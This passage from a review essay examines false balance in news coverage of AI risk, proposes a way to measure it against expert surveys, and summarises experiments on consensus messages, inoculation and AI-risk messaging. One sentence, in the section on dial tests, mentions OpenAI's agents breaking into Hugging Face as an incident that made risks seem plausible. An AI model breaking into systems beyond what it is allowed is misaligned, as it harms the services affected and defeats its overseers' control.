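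A rough count also gives the film some support. Weiss-Blatt places five of the 19 interviewees named in the Techdirt review, or 26 per cent, among the "doomers". In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent or more. The match is partly a coincidence. Her list may be incomplete, she treats Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari as alarmists of a different kind, and the number of interviewees is a poor guide to screen time. Yudkowsky is also nearly certain of extinction, whereas researchers needed only to give catastrophe a 25 per cent chance to be counted in that group. But the film does not obviously give worried people several times their share among researchers.

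The film's treatment of those people is harder to defend. Other reviewers, including some who were not attacking the safety movement, thought Roher was too gentle with everyone he interviewed. One thought that exaggeration by both the frightened and the enthusiastic interviewees made the first half feel like an advertisement for AI. Weiss-Blatt also makes a fair point about Harris, whom the film presents as between the two camps. His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to make the existential-risk community's messages more consistent. Viewers could have judged his role better if they had known that.

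A better version of the film might have kept the same guests, asked them harder questions, and told viewers how many researchers share each view. This is Dunwoody's weight-of-evidence approach, and it would have shown that Yudkowsky's position is a minority one without treating all concern about extinction as fringe.

### How to measure balance in AI news

No AI study found so far compares the balance of coverage with the measured spread of expert opinion. Boykoff and Boykoff could classify an article as balanced or not because climate scientists had largely agreed on the human role in climate change. Experts disagree about the danger from AI, so whether a researcher finds that the press plays it down or exaggerates it will depend on which experts the researcher assumes are right. A study needs to judge coverage against a survey of experts, and to do so on a specific claim instead of "AI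 risk" in general.

One suitable claim is that AI has at least a given chance of causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Coders would place each expert who comments on it in one of the three groups from the latest AI Impacts survey. These groups contained 49, 25 and 26 per cent of researchers, from least to most worried. Researchers could then add up the differences between each group's share of the coverage and its share of the survey, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total. The result is the percentage of coverage that would have to change groups to match expert opinion.

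| Coverage | Below 10% | 10 to 25% | 25% or above | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert from each end, with equal time | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25 points |
| Four experts, two of them from the lowest group | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 point |
| One expert from the lowest group | 100% | 0% | 0% | 51 points |
| One expert from the highest group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 74 points |

The last two rows show why nobody should apply the measure to single articles. A reporter who profiles one scientist has done nothing wrong. The measure tests whether an outlet's combined coverage over several months resembles the range of expert opinion.

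A workable study would need several other features:

- **Sampling.** The sample should include newspapers behind paywalls, broadcasts and popular online programmes. Researchers should draw a fixed number of items from each month and weight them by how much appeared that month, so that they can examine sudden surges separately from ordinary coverage.
- **Prominence.** Coders should record the words or minutes each source receives, the order in which sources appear, and whether the item led the page or programme. Without this, the study could not test CNN's complaint.
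- **Sources.** Researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians need separate categories, along with any funding or employment that gives them a stake. A warning from Anthropic's chief executive and one from an independent academic should not count as the same kind of evidence.
- **Scrutiny.** Coders should note whether the reporter challenged a claim, endorsed it or merely repeated it, and whether the item said how many experts agree. Merkley's results suggest that this last detail will often be missing.
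- **Reliability.** At least two people should code part of the sample without seeing the outlet's name. If a language model codes the rest, the researchers should publish its precision and recall for every category, and correct the totals for its errors.

Assigning sources to groups would be the hardest part, because few people in the news give a probability. Someone who calls AI "extremely dangerous" might mean a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a 90 per cent chance of mass unemployment. Coders would need a category for unclear statements, and it might be the largest. The researchers could shrink this category by looking up what each person has said elsewhere, but they would then be measuring the views of the people journalists choose rather than what audiences heard.

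The choice of survey would also affect the result. The latest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, so they are a doubtful standard for news from late 2026. The researchers should repeat their calculation with other surveys and other definitions of an expert. If an outlet looks one-sided by all of them, the finding would be about as solid as the early findings on climate. If the result changes with the survey, nobody can yet say whether the outlet's coverage is balanced.

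## Experiments on balanced reporting and manufactured doubt

Researchers test how balanced coverage affects readers by randomly assigning people to different versions of a story and comparing their answers afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the stories. These experiments examine how coverage affects belief, which is the last step in how money influences public opinion.

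### A full count of the experts

Koehler's test of false balance was demanding because he told every participant exactly how many experts were on each side. Some participants also read one comment from each side. He explained how he had picked the comments, so they gave no further information about the spread of opinion.

In three of his experiments, Americans recruited online (184, 275 and 281 people) estimated the overall scores that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good, and gave the other five divided or lukewarm reviews. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. One group also saw a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative.

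People who saw the conflicting lines distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films. The effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was largest in the experiment where participants had to rate each line first, which made sure that they read it. In that experiment, people who saw only the counts gave the good films 88.9 out of 100 on average, while people who also saw the conflicting lines gave them 84.0. The scores for the mediocre films hardly differed.

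Koehler then asked the participants how far the critics agreed in general. The average rating was 3.63 with the counts alone and 2.53 with the conflicting lines, a much larger effect than the one on the scores. After ten films, people had the impression that critics disagree, even though the counts showed widespread agreement about half the films.

In a fourth experiment, 393 people each saw one statement about economics and the percentages of leading economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Nearly all the economists agreed with two of the four statements. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

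Comments from both sides made the economists seem less united on the settled issues but barely changed perceived agreement on the disputed ones. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the settled issues to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement, so an editor probably can't solve the problem by moving the figures to the top. Staging a debate may be less misleading when the question really does divide specialists, such as whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10 per cent.

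The blurring effect was weakest on the most concrete question. When Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants may have understood the percentages and still felt that the experts disagreed.

Koehler offered four possible explanations. Readers may give a comment too much weight even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even though the researchers had told them he was not typical. Two opposed comments may lead readers to picture two camps and move their estimates towards an even split. Seeing a conflict may make readers feel generally uncertain. Finally, comments that cancel each other out may dilute the effect of the count.

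He thought dilution was the least likely explanation, because two typical, non-conflicting comments did not blur people's judgements in the same way. That evidence is fairly thin, because the judgements of people who saw typical comments fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

### Vaccines and autism

In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave each of 320 undergraduates one of four articles. Three presented claims about a link between vaccines and autism: one had claims for and against it, one had only claims for it, and one had only claims against it. The fourth was unrelated to health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and thought experts were less certain too. They were also less likely to say they would have their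 future children vaccinated.

*Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), a conference abstract, reports that the students read real news articles and that 80 of them read the balanced one. Real articles make an experiment more lifelike, but they also differ in ways other than balance, the objection Scheufele and Tewksbury raised to many framing studies. The abstract says readers of the balanced article were less certain than those in the other conditions. If that includes the students who read only claims of a link, the balanced article did more harm than one that only claimed a link. Perhaps readers trust balance more, or perhaps that particular article was more persuasive.

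Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, repeated the design with 327 participants. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that the perceived division explained the lower certainty, which supports the idea that coverage changes belief by changing perceived consensus. But Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned only the articles, not readers' perceptions of consensus. Some readers may have come to distrust vaccines first and then decided that experts must be divided, which would produce the same correlation.

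Other experiments had more mixed results. Corbett and Durfee (2004) added different material to a newspaper story about global warming. According to Koehler, references to other studies with opposite findings changed readers' views of how certain the science was, but a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley (2012), in *Conflicting stories about public scientific controversies*, gave 242 college students pairs of articles that agreed or disagreed. By Koehler's account, the conflicting articles made students more uncertain about one controversy and less uncertain about another.

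Doubt can also make people more worried. Doubt about climate science tends to reassure people, while doubt about a vaccine's safety makes them less willing to take it. NC State University's *Nuance or Conflict?* describes research on emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. When news stories emphasised conflict among scientists, readers who generally defer to scientists saw the technology as riskier. News that AI experts disagree about extinction could therefore alarm some readers, especially those who had assumed that no serious person believed in the danger.

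How a journalist conveys uncertainty may also matter. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments and found mostly negative effects when the public saw scientists in conflict, but not when it saw error ranges or probabilities. If this applies to AI, a reporter could do less damage by giving the spread of estimates in a survey than by quoting two respondents who disagree.

### Weight-of-evidence statements

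*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports three experiments on climate change that tested Dunwoody's remedy of telling readers how much support each side has. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of the expert consensus, even when the consensus view was also presented, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions grew stronger. Rapp said that when people hear about the consensus, "they take that up and they use it" (Northwestern University, 2022).

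This finding and Koehler's can both be correct, although they seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler gave everyone the count and tested whether comments still distorted their impressions. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helped people who had already encountered a contrarian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers begin by thinking that 65 per cent of experts agree. A contrarian lowers the figure to 60, and a statement then raises it to 80, but the statement alone would have raised it to 85. The statement would more than reverse the contrarian's effect, but the final estimate would still be 5 points lower than it would have been without the contrarian.

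How a statement about expert agreement is presented can also affect how well it works. Koehler cites research in which a vague remark, such as one saying that an expert belonged to a small minority, only partly removed the effect of false balance. He also cites an experiment in which figures about expert agreement protected beliefs about vaccines better when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority.

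Something similar may work on people who have reason to be sceptical. *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* analysed the answers of 863 unvaccinated people, some of whom had read a summary of the research on vaccine safety and others a US government page on the same subject. Those who read the summary were more likely to say there was more consensus than they had thought. The effect was small, though, and people may say this to be polite without having changed their minds much.

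### Consensus messages

A consensus message leaves out the dissenter and tells people, for instance, that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Such a message could raise public estimates of the consensus considerably. The public typically put the figure at between 57 and 67 per cent, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017).

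In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, which explains why correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement might matter. Most people can't assess climate research themselves, so they use agreement among scientists to judge the evidence. On this model, a person who learns that scientists agree becomes more convinced that climate change is real and worrying, and then more willing to support action against it.

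The legal scholar Dan Kahan objected in 2017 that, in van der Linden and colleagues' own data, people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The team had instead estimated an indirect effect by combining the message's effect on perceived consensus with the relationship between perceived consensus and other beliefs. Random assignment supports the first part of that calculation, but the second part is a correlation. People who already worry about the climate may assume that scientists share their view, in which case the calculation would exaggerate the message's effect.

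Researchers can detect smaller changes when they question the same people before and after the message, and several experiments that do this support the model. However, participants who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers hope to find.

Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested the message where a reader might come across it. They added two sentences on the scientific consensus near the end of a news story about climate change making beer more expensive. The 1,048 participants were Americans recruited online.

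| What participants saw before answering | Average estimate of agreement among climate scientists | Average belief in climate change (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9% | 5.04 |
| Article without the consensus | 80.9% | 5.13 |
| Article with the consensus | 84.6% | 5.16 |
| Consensus statement alone | 86.1% | 5.08 |

Two sentences at the end of a story about beer did almost as well as a bare statement of the consensus, but neither had a detectable effect on belief in climate change, its expected personal impact or support for action. An earlier pilot with 472 students found stronger belief and a greater sense of risk, but no more support for action. Conservatives did not react against the message in either experiment.

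Rode and colleagues noted that an effect on belief might exist but be too small for them to detect. Studies with more data suggest this is likely. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments and found that consensus messages raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and factual beliefs by 0.12. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the climate consensus message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and raised belief in climate change by at most 0.10, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

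In the pooled experiments, belief changed about a fifth as much as perceived consensus did. The beer article raised perceived consensus by 0.23 standard deviations, so at the same rate it would have raised belief by about 0.05. Rode's team would have needed roughly 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, but it had only about 260. These studies suggest that one consensus message has a small effect on belief and an even smaller one, if any, on policy support.

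### Why perceived consensus moves more easily than attitudes

Part of the reason is that the message contains the answer, so someone who has just read "97 per cent" can repeat the number without thinking further when asked for a percentage. In Rode's experiment, the message changed people's percentage estimates but did not make them detectably more likely to agree that "a vast majority" of climate scientists blame humans. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise, but some participants may also have remembered the number more than they revised their opinion.

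People can also accept that scientists agree and still distrust them. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans and asked them to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra point of consensus raised belief by an average of 0.24 points out of 100. A rise from 50 to 97 per cent agreement would therefore add about 11 points.

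As the imagined consensus grew, these people also rated the scientists who supported it as more skilled and, to a lesser extent, as more biased. Both inferences are reasonable. Scientists might agree because they are right, which is a reason to believe in climate change, or because they all lean the same way, which is a reason to discount the whole field. When Orchinik and colleagues gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science, participants rated the scientists as more skilled, and participants' belief in climate change rose by a further 2.4 points.

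When the consensus rose from 97 to 99 per cent, 54 per cent of participants lowered their belief. Random variation alone could make nearly half of them go down, because the average trend predicts a rise of only half a point for that step and few people answer so consistently on a 100-point scale. The figure is therefore weak evidence that participants were suspicious of near-unanimity. Better evidence of resistance is that 26 per cent tended to believe less as the consensus grew across the whole range.

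Attitudes to climate policy also depend on more than science. A voter who learns that scientists agree about the cause of warming may still oppose a carbon tax because of its cost, and one who already supports the tax doesn't need to be told that they agree. The same would apply to AI, where a person could accept that half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still think that a particular bill would do more harm than good.

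### Warnings and rebuttals

Campaigners against climate science have used lists of dissenting experts to try to make the scientific consensus seem weaker. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 was an early example. Many of its 105 signatories worked in fields unrelated to climate, and 12 denied having signed it. In a 2017 experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, van der Linden and colleagues used a later petition, whose organisers claimed the support of over 31,000 American scientists.

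The consensus message alone raised perceived consensus by about 20 points, and the petition alone lowered it by 9. Seeing both left it almost unchanged. The team then tried inoculation, warning people about the misleading claim before they saw it. A short warning, that some groups use misleading tactics to make scientists look divided, preserved about 6.5 points of the consensus message's effect. A detailed warning, which added that the names on the petition included Charles Darwin and that fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved about 13 points.

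Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that inoculation can work without mentioning the claim it guards against. In their first experiment, falsely balanced coverage lowered perceived consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. In the second, the same petition made strong supporters of free markets less convinced that humans cause warming and other people more convinced. Explaining how campaigns use fake experts, using the tobacco industry as an example, cancelled the petition's effects. People who understand how cigarette makers used doctors can apparently recognise the same technique on another subject.

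Inoculation could also be unfair. Telling readers that AI executives warn about extinction only to advertise their products would be a form of inoculation, and it might lower trust in those warnings even if the accusation were false.

Rebuttal comes after the misleading claim instead of before it. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported in 2019 that an advocate for science could reduce the damage a vaccine denier did either by correcting the facts or by exposing the denier's rhetorical technique. Doing both worked no better than doing one, so a scientist answering a denier live on air can use whichever method they are better at.

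Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, compared rebuttal with two measures a broadcaster could take: outnumbering the denier on a panel and warning viewers about false balance. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly students at German universities, learned about an invented disease and watched a mock television debate about its vaccine. The panel had either three advocates for science and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. In some versions an advocate answered the denier, and in others the advocates stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance, which did not say whether the debate they were about to watch was an example of it.

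The debate made participants less favourable to the vaccine in all three experiments. The table shows what share of the variation in their attitude changes each remedy explained, after controlling for the other remedies.

| What changed | Experiment | Rebuttal | Warning about false balance | Five advocates to one denier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | Second | 5.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
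| | Third | 11.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Intention to get vaccinated | Second | 7.8% | 3.7% | Under 0.1% |
| | Third | 12.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Confidence in the vaccine | Second | 10.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| | Third | 15.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Rebuttal worked best. The warning had a small but fairly consistent effect, though in the third experiment its effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from chance. Outnumbering the denier had no detectable effect on any measure, even when all the guests spoke. In the first experiment, with only 101 students, outnumbering had seemed to help when an advocate also answered the denier, but this effect did not appear in the two larger experiments. Inattention is unlikely to explain why outnumbering failed, because at least 80 per cent of participants could recall exactly how many advocates there had been.

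These results bear on two of Koehler's explanations. If opposed voices pull people towards an even split, a panel of five against one should have helped, but it did not. If people mistake a conflict staged by a journalist for a real division among experts, explaining the staging should help, and it did. This is only suggestive, because Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to the vaccine, not perceived consensus. Still, a programme on AI risk that matches its panel to expert opinion should probably also tell viewers what share of experts hold each view.

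### One article and years of coverage

Writers sometimes cite these experiments as evidence of what the news has done to the public. For example, in September 2025 journalists set President Trump's warnings about taking paracetamol in pregnancy against rebuttals from scientists, and *Paracetamol in pregnancy* cites Dixon and Clarke in arguing that this kind of coverage misled people. Dixon and Clarke showed that a balanced article can mislead students who read it for an experiment, but they could not show how many people read the real stories, how closely they read them, or what they believed a month later.

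Laboratory experiments can exaggerate the effect of an article in several ways. Participants have to pay attention, and Rode's team kept them on the page for at least 60 seconds. At home, many readers would never have reached the sentences about consensus near the end. Researchers also usually ask their questions right after participants finish reading. In Schmid's experiments, participants could not have had an earlier opinion about the vaccine, because the disease was made up.

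People are harder to influence on a subject they know. Jolley and Douglas (2014), in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, found that conspiracy material made people less willing to vaccinate. But in the first experiment of *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, a single piece of false information about COVID-19 vaccines did not change unvaccinated people's intentions. They had presumably already heard a great deal about those vaccines. Many people have not formed a firm opinion about AI risk, so a single message might influence them more.

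Experiments that show participants a single balanced story can also underestimate the effect of years of coverage. Koehler's participants needed only ten films to form a general impression that critics disagree, and most newspaper readers read more than ten articles. Some participants in climate experiments have read balanced stories for years. If those stories have already lowered their perceived consensus, one more will make little difference.

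The total effect of repeated balanced articles depends on how quickly each article's effect fades. Suppose that each article lowers perceived consensus by 1 point, and that a fixed share of the accumulated effect disappears before the next one. Over years of coverage, the loss levels off at 1 point divided by that share, which is about 1.1 points if nine tenths of the effect fades between articles and 10 points if only one tenth does. An experiment that measures beliefs once, immediately after reading, cannot show how quickly the effect fades.

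The effect of a correction can also change with time. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, about 120 people saw either unrelated material or one of three corrections of the claim that vaccines cause autism, and answered questions on two occasions. At first, people who had read a list of myths and facts believed the claim less than people who had seen a correction based on fear. By the second set of questions, the people who had read the list believed the claim more than those who had seen no correction. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs a larger replication before editors give up on such lists.

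## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Experiments on messages about AI risk mostly test warnings and arguments, and few measure how much people think experts agree. They are therefore better evidence of whether a message alarms people than of how balanced reporting affects what people think experts believe.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public?

Critics such as Weiss-Blatt argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

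Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI's catastrophic risks, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

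The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the second increase could be due to chance given the number of hypotheses tested. In the third study, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whether or not they had read the catastrophe headlines.

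One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and was indistinguishable from zero. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if headlines do distract people in this way, the effect is probably very small.

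This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes members of the public care less about bias or job losses, at least in the minutes afterwards. But the complaint is often about people with power. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that wanted to stop exaggerated fears from distracting policymakers. A member of the public can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. Nobody in the experiments had to divide up money or parliamentary time, so to test whether extinction warnings distract policymakers and funders, researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and bills over several years.

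Some readers have overlooked this difference. The LessWrong commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

### Arguments with and without counterarguments

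AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that Katja Grace ran with Nathan Young, the closest thing to a balance experiment on catastrophic AI risk. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

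In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 experiments. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100.

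The poll suggests that counterarguments can turn a mildly alarming message into a reassuring one, but it can't establish this. Grace and Young compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The first round was also very small. Grace and Young did not tell participants how many experts held each view or ask what they believed about expert agreement, which Koehler measured.

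The answer format also made a large difference. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem acceptable. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. The effect of changing the format between rounds could therefore be mistaken for a change of opinion.

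Grace and Young also included a control argument, which was introduced as a threat to humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Some of the changes in participants' estimates were evidently noise. One person, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

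The argument from expert opinion did worst. Only about 45 participants read each argument in the main round, so its exact rank means little, but a reader of the post offered a plausible explanation. In the argument, experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while participants' own estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. Someone who starts at 24 per cent and trusts experts should therefore lower their estimate.

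Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so accurate figures raise their estimates. Accurate figures about AI researchers' views could move people in both directions, alarming those who had dismissed the danger and reassuring those who had expected the worst. A researcher who reports only the average change could miss both effects. The message could also correct people's beliefs without having the effect campaigners might hope for.

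### Counterarguments with a speaker to answer them

An audience at Harvard became more worried about AI even after hearing counterarguments. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

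Participants were asked how likely extinction or comparable disempowerment would be if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the shift because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one.

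People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts came from two people. Newcomers may have changed their views more because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they were easier for any fluent speaker to persuade. Repeating the evening with a sceptical speaker, with everything else the same, would help to distinguish these explanations.

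The results may differ from those of the AI Impacts poll because Soares could answer each objection. Rebuttal was also the most effective remedy in the German experiments on a mock vaccine debate. But the Harvard study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, wrote the study, so they were assessing their own event. They acknowledge most of these limits.

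### Concrete harms and extinction

Campaigners, by contrast, test messages to learn what will make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition.

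Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall but came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health average was also low, mainly because one of its three messages did very badly.

The method makes people choose between themes, so one has to come last even if all six move people. The scores also reflect what people think would make them act, and focus groups gave a reason to doubt that they can predict this accurately. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected their own job prospects with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

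Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and write as advocates who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them personally, so the result goes partly against their instincts. But it also supports the strategy they recommend, which is to recruit people through everyday concerns and then press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They suggest psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, such as that people avoid thinking about death, but concede that nobody has tested these directly for AI. The ranking itself is believable, because Hoes and Gilardi also found that people take present harms more seriously.

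A real incident may make the more serious risks easier to believe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. According to the firm, people who had dismissed such dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

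Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story may not explain the whole effect. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign could win support for AI rules without raising worry about extinction, and raising that worry might add little support.

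### Counter-messages about jobs and innovation

The largest experiment on optimistic messages concerns jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table compares the answers of people who read each version with those of people who read no statement, 64 per cent of whom wanted politicians to intervene.

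| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No detectable change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |

The pessimistic statement changed demand for intervention by more than twice as much as the optimistic one. The balanced statement also raised that demand, but it made people less willing to sign any of three petitions, one for each point of view. A two-sided message may therefore persuade people that a problem deserves attention while making them less willing to act on it. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but about 3 per cent did.

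About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups. If the groups were of similar size, this follow-up would probably have detected effects as large as the original ones but could easily have missed effects half that size. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government, which both happened in between, could also have affected the answers. Still, this is the best evidence so far on how long the effect of a single message about AI lasts, and it suggests that most of the effect disappears. The study may even overstate the effect of such messages, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

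Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about energy on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI makes buildings more efficient and helps monitor the environment, while others read that it uses as much electricity as some countries. The favourable message raised expectations of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 29.4. The messages changed attitudes to regulation much less. The unfavourable message raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points. Support fell by 4.2 points after the favourable message, but that change could have been due to chance.

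The unfavourable message also made people expect AI to be worse for humanity, by 10.5 points, although it discussed only energy and emissions. The favourable message had no comparable effect. The favourable text concentrated on building efficiency while the unfavourable one covered AI more broadly, so the difference may come from their subjects rather than from bad news being more persuasive.

In another test of industry arguments, the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, showed American voters unattributed statements by well-known people. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 35 per cent agreed with David Sacks that the country should remove red tape to help its AI companies win, and 21 per cent disagreed. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters almost evenly,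 at 32 per cent to 31. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment. That statement is much easier to accept than a position on regulation, so its greater support is weak evidence of how voters would respond in an argument over a bill.

### Competition with China

The argument that regulation would let China win features heavily in the campaigns against state AI laws, including the paid influencer videos. Yet there is no known randomised test of it from 2025 or 2026. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* includes survey experiments on the subject, but they predate ChatGPT.

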